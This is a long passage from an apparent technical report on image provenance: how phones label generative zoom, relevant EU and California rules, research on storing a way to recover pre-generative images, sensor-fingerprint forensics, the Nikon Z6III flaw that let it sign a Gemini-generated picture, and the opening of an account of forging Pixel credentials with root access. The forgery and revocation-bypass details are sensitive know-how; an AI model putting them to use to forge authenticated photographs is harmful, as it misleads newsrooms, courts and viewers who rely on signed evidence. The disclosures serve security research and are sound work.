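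The identifier specifies the model less precisely than the measurement in an attestation does. In C2PA's examples, it is a web address, which doesn't specify the model's weights. A company could update the model at the same address, and someone investigating an old photograph would not know which version had generated the window.

A signer can also mark where a change was made. In the white paper's example, a generative tool removed a tree from a JPEG, and a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels marks the affected area. An app could draw that rectangle over the picture. Regions can also be polygons, stretches of video or audio, or passages of text. C2PA recommends recording regions, but a tool that doesn't work in clearly defined ones may leave them out.

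For a zoomed landscape, the region would probably be the whole frame, so a viewer would learn very little from it. Regions would be far more useful in pictures of people. The manifest could mark everything except the people as altered, and a viewer of the protest photograph would know to trust the outline of a face more than the slogan above it.

Signers may not apply the source types consistently, though. C2PA's white paper reserves "trained algorithmic media" for content that a model created entirely, without pre-existing media as the main input. But one of its examples uses that value for an enhanced version of an existing picture, although "composite with trained algorithmic media" would fit the definitions better. The white paper is guidance and the mistake is small, but a developer who copied the example would label a zoomed photo of a deer as entirely generated.

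### Where noise reduction ends

IPTC's vocabulary allows "non-generative AI" in a computational capture but doesn't define the term. It lists noise reduction under a separate term, "algorithmically-altered media", but only when a human started or configured it. If a phone removes noise automatically while merging frames, its maker can use the computational capture label as long as it considers the phone's neural network non-generative. Samsung called its Moon feature detail enhancement, and a maker that saw a similar feature that way today could also choose the computational capture label.

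Reynolds, who works on Google's Pixel camera, does not see a sharp boundary. He told Johnson that "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts." He has a point, since a conventional denoising network also fills gaps from its training, but there are two mathematically different ways to fill them.

Suppose engineers train a network to make the smallest possible average squared error. Its ideal output is x̂ = E[x | s], the average of all the candidate pictures, weighted by probability. Where the candidates disagree, the average is blurry, and the blur warns the viewer that the camera didn't know. An ideal generative model instead picks one candidate, x′, at random from p(x | s). Given the readings, x′ and the true picture x are independent draws from the same distribution, so

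E‖x′ − x‖² = 2 · E‖x̂ − x‖²

The generated picture looks sharper, but its expected squared error is twice as large. Viewers also can no longer see which parts of the picture the sensor's readings did not determine.

Someone with access to the model could therefore test it by running it repeatedly on the same readings with different random noise and marking the areas where the results differ. The eight faces from one portrait are an informal version of this test. Differences would show that the readings did not determine the detail, but matching results would prove less, because a model that has memorised the Moon draws the same craters every time. The test also doesn't give a clear boundary, because real networks mix both kinds of training and a maker can fix the random noise so that every run gives the same result.

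A viewer who has only the signed JPEG cannot use this test, or any other, to check the maker's choice of label. The ordinary version that the Pixel saves beside each zoomed picture would help. When a generative tool has modified a picture, C2PA's guidance is to start the manifest with a reference to the earlier version, so a viewer who obtained both files could confirm that they belong together and compare them. But this only works if the maker declares the generative step. If the maker labels it as computational capture instead, the manifest need not mention an earlier version, and the phone may not have kept one.

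A laboratory can do better by testing the phone model instead of a single photograph. It could photograph blurred text and faces, as ibreakphotos did with a blurred Moon, and look for detail that the blurred originals lack. This would catch a maker that mislabels a feature on every phone. The result would hold only for the software version and the kinds of subject tested, so a laboratory that tried only text and faces would have missed the detail Samsung phones added to the Moon.

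### The case for labelling everything

Google labels ordinary photographs as well as generated ones. Google's Lynch and Hanna explain that if companies label only synthetic pictures, people wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are free of AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Most synthetic pictures will lack a label because their makers don't want one or someone has removed it, so labelling only synthetic pictures can make deception easier. Lynch and Hanna would rather divide pictures into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without, so that a missing label means only that the origin is unknown.

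This is a good argument for labelling widely, but a label can still produce the implied truth effect through what it omits. Someone who reads "Media captured with a camera", with no line about AI, will conclude that AI generated none of the picture. Whether that is right depends on where the maker drew the line between enhancement and generation. The phrase "verifiable proof" is also too strong. A viewer can verify that Google's app recorded "computational capture" and that nobody has changed the record since, but the record still comes from the device it describes.

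Google's help page is worded more carefully than its blog. It says the information in Content Credentials comes from the app or device maker, and warns that the credentials do not show whether a picture is real or fake.

Others object to the word "captured". The novelist John Scalzi, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025), argues that the output of Pro Res Zoom is not a photo, because the software makes up details that seem reasonable. That hardly matters in a picture of a deer, but Scalzi is right about a number plate, because a court must not rely on digits that are only plausible. Google deserves credit for labelling the zoom and keeping the ordinary version, but both are the company's choices.

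### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties began to apply in August 2026, limits that choice in Europe. Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

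The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, interpret these duties. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the exemption covers standard editing "that does not change substance or meaning", and that the marking must meet the generally accepted state of the art, allowing for cost and proportionality.

Whether processing changes a picture's meaning is a better test than the type of algorithm, but it is hard to apply to a camera. The same model can sharpen a deer's fur, which leaves the meaning intact, and change a digit on a number plate, which alters it. Its maker has to decide how to label its output before anyone knows what people will photograph. The cautious choice is to mark every output, as Google does. A maker that instead called its model an editing aid would be the first to judge whether it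 changes meaning, and a regulator would have to test the phone to dispute that judgement.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed those duties from January to August 2026 and added duties for makers of capture devices, including phones, cameras and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, makers must offer a hidden disclosure in captured content and switch it on by default, as far as technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

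That disclosure must convey the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date when the device created or altered the content. It doesn't have to say whether a generative model supplied any of the detail, so a phone that adds craters to a blurred photo of the Moon could still comply with the capture-device rules. SB 942's separate rules for AI providers might require that information for some zoom features, depending on whether the model counts as a publicly accessible system with more than a million monthly users.

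## Recovering the picture from before the generative step

A viewer who reads "Edited with AI tools" learns that a model changed a photograph, but not what the photograph looked like before. In April 2026 a team from Samsung and the University of Toronto proposed a way to recover the earlier picture. The camera would store a small neural network in each image file, and anyone with the file could use the network to undo the generative step, at least approximately.

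The team's examples show why a viewer might want to recover the earlier picture. One model sharpened the characters GQB on a licence plate into 608. Another, which enlarges pictures, turned brown eyes green. In a photograph of distant text, AI enhancement changed a word to "mall", and a closer photograph confirmed that it was "mail". The team picked the plate by hand as a striking case, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

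Super-resolution, which enlarges pictures and adds sharpness, can also damage QR codes. *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution* (Rocafort, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the small details it can alter, sometimes so badly that a phone no longer scans them. A user will notice when a code won't scan, but nothing looks wrong with "Mall" because it is a correctly spelled word.

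### Why training for realism invents detail

Engineers train an image network by giving it degraded pictures and scoring its output with a formula called the loss. A reconstruction loss, such as mean squared error, compares the output with the original pixel by pixel. It favours a blurry average of all the possible originals, so a digit that could be an 8 or a 6 comes out blurred.

A perceptual loss instead passes both pictures through another network, often one trained to recognise objects, and compares the features it detects. An output can then score well with the right kind of texture in slightly the wrong place. An adversarial loss, a common generative loss, comes from a network trained to distinguish outputs from real photographs. The image network scores well when this other network classifies its outputs as real. Real licence plates have no smudges halfway between 8 and 6, so a crisp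 6 scores better than a smudge even when the true digit was 8.

A cleverer loss would not remove the conflict, as Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved. They measured realism by how often an ideal observer could tell a method's pictures from real ones:

p = ½ + ½ · d(real, output)

Here d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of pictures, and ranges from 0 to 1. At d = 0 the observer can only guess. A method could achieve that by ignoring its input and returning a random real photograph, so a perfectly realistic result can still be very inaccurate. Blau and Michaeli showed that a method can't be both as accurate and as realistic as we like. Near the limit, engineers can improve one only by giving up some of the other, whichever measure of error they choose.

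Even without generative training, a network can damage a picture. In one experiment, Blau and Michaeli added noise to a grid of handwritten digits in which some squares were blank, then chose the single most probable picture for each square. As the noise grew, the method invented no detail but replaced more and more digits with blank squares.

### Marking the doubtful pixels

An earlier proposal would only have recorded where a model might have invented something. In 2024, Punnappurath, Zhao and two colleagues suggested storing a mask, a black-and-white map of the doubtful pixels, in every photograph (*Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images*). Three of the four later worked on the recovery method.

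They describe two ways to make the mask. The first is for a camera maker that has bought a finished model and can't alter it. The camera fits a smooth formula that converts the model's input colours to its output colours. The formula can reproduce a change in brightness or tint, but not a new object. In one test, an exposure-correction model added cloud-like shapes to a part of the sky so overexposed that it held no information. The formula couldn't reproduce the shapes, so subtracting its result from the model's output revealed them.

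A maker that trains its own model can take a more direct approach: train the network with a reconstruction loss, save a copy, and continue training with a generative loss. The camera then runs both versions and marks in a mask the pixels where they differ by more than a threshold. When Punnappurath and colleagues did this with a super-resolution model, the generative version changed a Korean character and turned a 9 and a 6 into zeros, and the mask correctly covered all three.

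At full resolution, a mask for a 12-megapixel photograph takes about 150 to 300 KB. Halving its width and height cuts this to between 64 and 96 KB, or 2 to 3% of a typical file. But a mask stores only one bit per pixel, so a viewer who sees a marked licence plate knows not to rely on the digits but can't tell whether the camera altered a legible number or drew one over a grey smear. Someone also has to choose the threshold for marking a pixel, which brings back the problem of deciding which changes matter.

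### Storing a way back

The recovery method is possible because the camera briefly holds two pictures, the one that goes into the generative step, u, and the one that comes out, y. It works as follows:

1. Before the camera goes on sale, engineers train an encoder and a decoder on many pairs of such pictures. They train a separate encoder for each kind of processing, such as enlarging text or brightening dark scenes.
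2. When someone takes a photograph, the encoder turns y into 64 numbers for each pixel, which describe the pixel and its surroundings.
3. The decoder, a tiny network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, takes these numbers and the pixel's position. It predicts the residual, the amount by which the generative step changed that pixel.
4. The camera compares the prediction with the real difference between y and u, and adjusts the decoder to fit this one photograph. It does this 1,000 times, using 65,536 randomly chosen pixels each time. The encoder stays fixed.
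5. The camera saves y as the photograph, with the encoder and the fitted decoder as metadata. Together they take 180 KB.

Later, anyone can compute the recovered picture û at each pixel p:

û(p) = y(p) − D(E(y)(p), p)

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The viewer needs only the file, and not the phone or its software. If the maker published the encoder separately, each file would need just the 53 KB decoder, but somebody would have to keep that encoder available for as long as the photographs mattered.

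A viewer can also use the predicted residual as a mask by marking every pixel where the residual is large. Unlike the earlier proposal, this lets viewers choose their own threshold.

### How close the recovery comes

The team had no access to the intermediate pictures inside real cameras, so they used public datasets and published models as stand-ins. For natural scenes they used the DIV2K dataset and two versions of Real-ESRGAN, a super-resolution network, one with generative training and one without. The output of the version without generative training stood in for the original. For text they generated 2,000 images and sharpened them with MARCONet. For dark scenes they used the 500 photographs of the LOL dataset and brightened them with AutoDIR, a diffusion model.

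They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts the mean squared error (MSE) into decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The method averaged 33.0 decibels (dB) on natural scenes, 31.3 dB on text and 36.3 dB on dark scenes. Higher scores are better, and an increase of 10 dB means the squared error is a tenth as large. At 33 dB, the typical error is roughly 6 levels on a scale where the highest pixel value is 255, which few people would notice if it were spread evenly.

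Several other methods, including SIREN, NeRF and one based on hash tables, also store a picture in a small network. They performed well when the team trained them from scratch for each image, but that took minutes. When every method had only a few seconds at capture, the new one was the most accurate.

The team also tried to recover the originals without any stored information, using a 64 MB network whose only input was the finished picture. This worked well on natural scenes but failed on text and dark scenes. Text with different amounts of blur can become the same sharp text after processing, so the finished picture no longer shows how blurred the original was. That is a good reason to store something at capture, because a court would want to know how blurred a licence plate originally was.

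A simpler alternative is to compress the difference between the two pictures as a JPEG and store that. The team compared the options on pictures of about 12 megapixels:

| What the file stores | Size | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and fitted decoder | 180 KB | 35.1 dB |
| Difference as a JPEG, quality 4 | 181 KB | 27.4 dB |
| Difference as a JPEG, quality 15 | 277 KB | 32.5 dB |
| Difference as a JPEG, quality 30 | 416 KB | 34.7 dB |
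| Mask, plus networks fitted only to the marked pixels | 401 KB | 30.3 dB |

The learned method is the most compact, but JPEG at 416 KB comes within half a decibel of it and is a long-established format that needs no neural network to read. The extra 236 KB might be worth storing for evidence that someone may want to examine in twenty years.

### What an average error hides

PSNR averages over the whole picture, while the harm may sit in a tiny part of it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the method recovers a 12-megapixel photograph perfectly except for a licence plate of 3,000 pixels, where every pixel is wrong by 100 levels:

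MSE = 3,000 × 100² / 12,000,000 = 2.5

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 2.5) ≈ 44 dB

This score is well above every average the team reported, even though the plate could be unreadable or show the wrong number. The same error would also be hard to spot in a more typical result. A score of 35.1 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of about 20. The ruined plate would raise that error to 22.5 and lower the score by half a decibel.

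The fitting process has the same weakness. Of the 65,536 pixels in each random sample, only about 16 would come from the plate. When the team sampled pixels with large errors more often, average PSNR fell slightly to 34.3 dB. Average PSNR is the wrong test for this variant, because it would barely change even if every plate became readable.

Research on super-resolution supports the concern. Rocafort and colleagues showed people 723 enlarged pictures beside the originals and asked whether the meaningful content had changed. At least twelve people judged each picture. Their judgements had a correlation of only about 0.45 with PSNR, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and more than 0.8 with some newer measures. *Hallucination Score* (2025) says that errors in text are often striking even when the difference in pixels is small. *VHA* (2026) makes the same criticism of both PSNR and LPIPS, a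 measure based on the features a neural network detects.

The method may still recover plates well. In the published examples, it restored GQB, the original Chinese characters and the "i" in "mail". A more convincing test would count how many of several hundred plates and QR codes a person or a scanner reads correctly after recovery.

### What the method needs from the maker

Fitting the decoder took about 3 seconds on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. The team did not try it on a phone. A phone's chip is much weaker, and on a Pixel, fitting the decoder would add to the four or five seconds that the zoom model already takes. Waiting until the phone is charging would help, but the phone would have to keep both pictures until it had finished.

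The recovered picture is also only as authentic as u. Punnappurath and colleagues point out that many phones merge a burst of exposures into one composite raw file, and that a generative model in the merging step could add invented content to that file. A decoder fitted later in the pipeline would then recover a picture that already contained the invented content.

The proposal leaves the stored network unsecured, so a forger could take a genuine photograph of a car, make a copy with a different licence plate, and fit a decoder that "recovers" the copy. Anyone who ran the decoder would conclude that the camera had altered the plate. A C2PA signature would prevent this if the hard binding covered the bytes that hold the network. It would not stop the camera's maker from doing the same, because the maker's software produces u, y and the decoder before anything signs them.

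A maker with enough storage could keep the earlier picture itself, as Apple keeps a signed negative. A compressed 12-megapixel photograph takes 2 to 4 MB, and the learned method saves over 90% of that space. However, its approximation is less accurate than a stored original and, unlike the original, will never match a hash that the camera signed at capture.

All these schemes need the device maker's cooperation, because nobody else has u. Samsung's researchers worked on both proposals, which is encouraging. But a company that describes its generative model as noise reduction would have no reason to store a mask or a decoder for it.

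### Sensor noise as an outside check

Forensic examiners have long had a technique that needs no help from the maker. Each cell in an image sensor reads slightly high or slightly low, by a proportion that stays the same from one picture to the next. This pattern, photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), differs between sensors and works as a fingerprint. In a simple model the sensor records

Y = (1 + K) · X + noise

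where X is the light from the scene and K is the fingerprint. An examiner takes many pictures from one camera, uses a denoising filter to remove the visible content, and combines what remains into an estimate of K. Comparing this with the noise in a disputed picture gives a match score, and a score above 60 usually counts as a match. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, cite a validation on more than a million images, in which that threshold caught 97.6% of true matches with one false alarm in 100,000.

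The fingerprint should also be missing wherever someone has pasted in other content, and examiners use such gaps to find edits. A gap could in principle expose digits that a camera generated, but the 3,000-pixel plate is probably too small, since the 128-by-128-pixel windows that examiners commonly use contain over five times as many pixels.

Neural processing weakens the fingerprint further. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (Korus and Memon, 2019) compares different ways of developing raw files from one camera. Conventional software gave average match scores of 470 for long exposures and 807 for short ones. A neural network that brightens short exposures gave 13, far below the threshold. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (Joshi, Korus and colleagues, 2020) compares the results of processing the same raw files with up to 13 programs and networks.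 Fingerprints of the same camera from different pipelines had an average correlation of only 0.38, and the neural networks tended to distort them most.

Processing can also create false matches, because phones of the same model run the same software, which can leave the same faint pattern in all their pictures. *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification* (Nisar Bhat and Bianchi, 2022) found that this made different Samsung phones appear to be the same device, and warned of the consequences for court evidence. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues traced such matches on several Galaxy models to a diagonal pattern. Building the reference fingerprint from raw captures eliminated the false matches on the Galaxy S phones they tested, but an examiner needs the phone itself to take raw captures.

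The most recent evidence is more hopeful. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, tested 30 phones, including the Pixel 10 Pro, Galaxy S25 Ultra and iPhone 17 Pro Max. At a 5% false-match rate, the standard score identified the right phone for only 11.2% of pictures from iPhones running iOS 26.1. The rate rose to 93.8% when they subtracted the average score each picture got against other phones of the same model and software, which removes much of the shared pattern. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the rate rose only from 50.8% to 60%.

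Loison and colleagues conclude that processing masks the fingerprint without erasing it. They had at most six phones for each combination of model and software, and they consider a 5% error rate too high for forensic work. They also excluded pictures with digital zoom, so their result does not cover pictures that Google's diffusion model rebuilds. Even a perfect match would identify only the phone, and a genuine phone can still change "mail" to "mall" in a picture.

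General detectors of AI images can't fill the gap. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve of them on real smartphone photographs, using 9,115 photographs in most cases. With thresholds based on recent AI images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the real photographs as fake. The data don't establish that the phones' own neural processing caused these errors, though it is a plausible cause. Only two detectors raised more false alarms on phones with heavier processing, while four raised fewer, and almost none of the photographs came from phones released after 2020.

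Korus and Memon suggested using neural processing to help forensic examiners. They trained a camera pipeline together with a forensic detector, and the pipeline learned to leave faint marks in its pictures, much like a watermark. After simulated shrinking and recompression, the detector identified which of four kinds of editing a picture had undergone, if any, with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary pipeline. A maker would have to build this into the camera, and the marks were designed to reveal later editing, not detail that the camera itself had generated.

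## A camera that signed a picture it never took: the Nikon Z6III

The detail a Pixel phone generates at high zoom comes from software that Google chose to put in the camera app. With the Nikon Z6III, a full-frame mirrorless camera, a generated picture came in from outside through multiple exposure, an ordinary creative feature unrelated to AI.

### From launch to revocation

Nikon (2025) released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025, bringing C2PA signing to a Nikon product for the first time. The signing service was aimed mainly at media organisations and professional creators. Owners registered with Nikon's cloud, applied for a certificate and loaded it onto the camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that Nikon described the function as a beta, but it was open to the public.

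A week later, on 3 September, the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken, and announced this the same day in FM Forums' *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025) and elsewhere. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Its notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), mentions "an issue" without describing it.

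Horshack's first test picture was a photograph of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", taken with a second Z6III that had no certificate. On 12 September he presented a picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying a passenger jet. He had generated it with Google's Gemini, and his Z6III had signed it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* includes the picture and his account of it. The pug has a purple tint because Horshack had not finished the colour conversion.

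Anyone can get a signed fake by pointing a signing camera at a monitor, but the flaw made the fake harder to detect. A photographed screen can show reflections, a pixel grid or a suspiciously flat subject, which an examiner can look for. Horshack's pug image had none of these signs because it was an exact digital copy of the source.

On 19 September Nikon e-mailed registered owners that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but September fits better because they wrote in a summary dated 23 April 2026 that a validator accepted the image more than six months after the revocation.

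The service has not returned. On 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) described it as still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 on 14 October, and the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) mentions neither C2PA nor multiple exposure.

### The assumption that failed

Multiple exposure blends two or more shots into one JPEG. An overlay option lets the photographer use a raw file already on the memory card as the first shot. According to Horshack's report in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, the camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file, even one from another Z6III. It then signed the blend as its own capture, even when nothing visible in the picture came from its own sensor.

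The camera checked that the file was in the right format, but Thom Hogan, who writes about Nikon cameras, points out in Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* that it did not check whether the file was authenticated. In effect, Nikon treated its proprietary raw format as evidence that a Nikon sensor had produced the data, but Horshack wrote software that could put any picture into that format.

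In the toy camera, the picture depended only on the sensor's readings, so y = f(s). The overlay option changes this to y = f(s, r), where r is a file from the card. Attesting f reveals nothing about r, which may be unrelated to the scene in front of the lens.

Nikon seems to have considered a closely related problem. It said in a footnote to its announcement that the camera does not embed provenance information in images edited in-camera, and in another that unspecified restrictions apply to shooting while the function is on. Blending a new exposure with a stored file is arguably both shooting and editing. The Z6III treated it as shooting, so the rule about edits did not apply.

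Even perfect protection for the private key would not have stopped the camera from signing the pug, because the request came from Nikon's own firmware, working as Nikon had programmed it. Horshack doubted that the camera had the kind of secure hardware C2PA recommends for storing keys, and if he is right, that is a separate weakness.

### What the signature still proved

Nikon's announcement promised that owners could "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Horshack's two test pictures show how far the signed facts are from that promise:

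| What a viewer might conclude | Photograph from the second Z6III | Generated pug |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine Z6III signed the file | True | True |
| It used a key that Nikon had certified | True | True |
| It signed at the recorded time | True, if its clock was right | True, if its clock was right |
| Nobody has altered the signed picture since | True | True |
| A Nikon camera took the photograph | True | False |
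| The camera that signed it took the photograph | False | False |

Cryptography supports the first, second and fourth rows. The time is less certain, because the owner sets the camera's clock. In the FM Forums thread, one owner noticed that his clock was an hour slow. Even a correct clock would record only when the camera made the blend, and the picture inside it could be years older.

The last two rows depend on how Nikon wrote its firmware, and no signature check can test them. Nikon's promise was literally true for the first test picture, since a Nikon camera had taken it, but a picture editor checking whether this photographer's camera had been at the scene would still have got the wrong answer.

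The Z6III was a legitimate signer by every test a verifier could apply. Nobody impersonated Nikon, and Nikon did not intend to sign anything false.

### Why revocation did not settle the matter

Suspending the service stopped new owners from installing certificates, but it did not immediately remove them from cameras that already had them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera loses its certificate only when it next synchronises with Nikon's cloud, so an owner who never synchronised could go on signing. A forger would avoid synchronising, so protection against forgeries depended on whether the people checking pictures would learn of the revocation.

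Nikon turned off its own online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6III, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Other verification sites continued to accept the forged pictures. They could have checked for revocation using code in C2PA's open-source software, but the check was off by default. When Horshack forced it on, his forgeries failed verification.

The check uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier asks a server whether a certificate is still good. The query can reveal to the server's operator that somebody is examining a picture signed with that certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA made revocation checks optional because of such privacy concerns. They consider this a needless mistake, because a verifier could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates and search it privately. C2PA's specification, however,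 forbids such lists.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* for the open-source library still gives "false" as the default for `ocsp_fetch`, the setting that lets the library query the server. With it off, the library can detect a revocation only from status information stored in the file. A camera can store this information when it signs, but the certificate is still valid at that point, and a forger has no reason to add a record of the revocation later.

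Two gaps remain even with the setting on. If the file already contains a usable status response, the library uses it instead of querying the server, unless the developer also enables a second setting that forces a fresh query. And if the server does not answer, the library records this but does not fail the file, as the source code in Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.2* shows. This leniency can reasonably be defended, because an outage at one company could otherwise make thousands of genuine photographs fail. But it also lets a forged picture pass whenever the verifier is offline.

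Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a command-line program for reading manifests, to make it check by default whether a certificate has been revoked. The change history in docs.rs' *c2patool 0.26.26*, which runs to February 2026, does not list this change. It does show that in October 2025 the program began checking by default whether a certificate comes from a trusted issuer. This helps against certificates that forgers make themselves, but it does not detect whether a trusted issuer has since revoked a certificate.

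In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues reported checking the forged Nikon image with two validators from C2PA's approved list. Adobe Inspect showed the signature as valid and Verifieddit showed it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit may have rejected the picture for some other reason. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, in January 2026, but version 2.4 still doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates.

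Revocation also affected honest owners, whom Nikon told by e-mail that their credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". C2PA's older security document describes a gentler approach, in which trusted timestamps let an authority revoke only some of a certificate's signatures. If a thief steals a key in June, photographs from January can stay valid. Nikon had no such cut-off date, because the flaw had existed since the service began, and nothing in a signed file reliably distinguished an honest capture from a forged one. Apple's later system can revoke a single photograph, but even with that ability Nikon would have needed a way to tell which photographs were forged.

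### Three ways to fix the camera

The simplest fix is to stop signing pictures taken in multiple-exposure mode. Horshack suggested it, and PetaPixel thought it would not limit the function much. That is surely right for news photographers, since a picture that superimposes two moments is rarely news evidence. But artists who make double exposures and want to show that no AI was involved would lose the signature. Nikon could limit this loss by withholding the signature only when the photographer uses a stored file, and continuing to sign blends of fresh exposures.

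A second option, which both PetaPixel and Hogan raise, is to accept a stored file as part of a signed blend only if the file is itself authenticated. Photographers could still use overlays, but not with old pictures or pictures from an unregistered camera. Because Nikon has invalidated every certificate it issued before the suspension, no Z6III file from that period should qualify. The camera would also have to verify signatures itself, and doing that properly requires up-to-date revocation information, which a camera in the field often can't get. Even then, a blend of two genuine photographs could create a false picture, for example by putting a politician from one rally in front of the crowd from another.

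The camera could use the manifest to warn viewers about that. It could list the stored raw file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for a file used to make a new one. The manifest would also need an accurate source type. "Composite capture" means a mix of elements that are all captures of real life, which would suit a blend of authenticated photographs. The camera can't verify that the contents of an unsigned raw file came from real life, so the accurate choice for a blend that includes one is plain "composite", which allows for generated elements.

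Recording ingredients would preserve every feature of the camera, though a photographer might not want to disclose which earlier picture went into a blend. Most of the burden would fall on viewers, because the pug picture would still pass every cryptographic check, and only someone who opened the details and understood the word "composite" would know it was a blend. For a service that sells credibility to newsrooms, the best policy is probably to refuse to sign blends that contain unauthenticated files and to record the ingredients of the rest.

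Any of these fixes would have to reach cameras whose owners don't want the fix. PetaPixel hoped that Nikon could use its cloud to block signing on cameras without a particular firmware version. Google's certificate authority similarly checks a phone's security patches before issuing a certificate for a photograph. Nikon's certificates stayed on the camera, so an owner could avoid such a check until the certificate expired by keeping the camera offline.

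In September 2025 Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to respond quickly and comprehensively. That was a fair judgement of the first three weeks of Nikon's response, but it is harder to defend now that the service has been off for more than a year.

Simple testing could have prevented this. Nikon's engineers needed to list every feature that can bring a file from the memory card into a signed JPEG, and try each one with a file from another camera. An outsider with two cameras ran such a test within a week of the release. Hogan blames Nikon for not giving independent experts its firmware before release, and for having no formal way for them to report what they find. His own bug reports go through a product manager at Nikon's American branch. heise online proposes that camera makers check each other's firmware for such gaps, even if that delays new products. Hogan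 suggests that Nikon have Horshack sign a confidentiality agreement and try to break the fix, which seems more practical because competitors may be reluctant to share unreleased code.

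## Forged captures from genuine Android phones

The Z6III signed a generated picture because a feature of its firmware accepted one. An attacker who controls a phone's operating system does not need such a feature. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture whose valid credentials from Google's Pixel Camera app identified it as an unedited photograph. He explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that this required neither a fake phone nor a stolen key. He chose Android because Google's camera app had reached C2PA's highest assurance level, and he wanted to attack the strongest design available.

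### The Pixel 10's chain of checks

Google designed its chain so its certificate authority could check a phone over the internet without learning who owns it. Lynch and Hanna describe a series of links that starts when the phone is switched on.

The Pixel's Tensor processor supports the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard method of deriving secrets during start-up. Each layer of software receives a secret computed from the previous layer's secret and the new layer's hash:

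cₙ₊₁ = F(cₙ, H(Lₙ₊₁))

Here c₀ is a secret unique to the chip, L is a layer of software and F is a one-way function. If someone alters a layer, that layer and all later ones get different secrets, so they cannot produce the original software's keys. Separately, Android's verified boot checks that the maker has signed each layer. Remote Key Provisioning supplies the phone with short-lived certificates for its attestation keys, so Google does not have to install permanent ones at the factory.

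The next link is Android Key Attestation. When the camera app asks for a new signing key, the phone produces a signed description of that key and its own state. The description shows whether the bootloader is locked, meaning it will start only an operating system signed by the maker. It also shows how recently the operating system, the bootloader and the firmware received security patches.

The same description contains the name of the app that requested the key and its developer's signing certificate, so a copycat app with the right name but the wrong developer would fail this check. The description also shows that the phone created the key inside the Titan M2. That chip has passed the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

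Google's authority then issues a certificate for the key, which the phone uses for one photograph. Google uses attestation to prevent fraudulent requests. Authorities more commonly require a user account, but that would give Google a record linking people to their certificates. Google's authority also does not log IP addresses.

The last link is the clock behind the phone's own timestamps. Without a timestamp, a photograph's credentials stop validating when the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues cite an image from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The Pixel's secure clock synchronises regularly with a trusted source while the phone is online, and keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays powered on.

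### What Level 2 requires

C2PA's security requirements cover several areas, including the security of content and assertions while a product generates and transfers them, the environment in which it does so, and the signing key. Level 2 requires hardware-backed storage for the key and dynamic evidence about the device, but a company can join the programme without meeting Level 2. The rule of thumb in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* is that a phone or camera needs Level 1.

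C2PA says people can use the levels to gain confidence that nobody has compromised a product. But it defines the dynamic evidence as the security state "at the time of certificate issuance". If someone takes over the phone a minute later, the certificate will still show Level 2. A phone that signs offline presumably needs its certificate beforehand, so the check may have happened some time before the owner presses the shutter.

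### A protected key and a false request

Buchanan's forgeries depended on root access, full control of the operating system. He first gained it with a low-cost hardware attack that disturbs the phone until it makes an error he could exploit. By the time he published, others had released software that gave root access on fully patched Pixels.

Root access did not let him copy the signing key out of the secure chip, but he could still use it. On Android, the operating system tracks which app may use which key, so an attacker who controls it can make a request in the camera app's name, and the chip will sign whatever the request contains.

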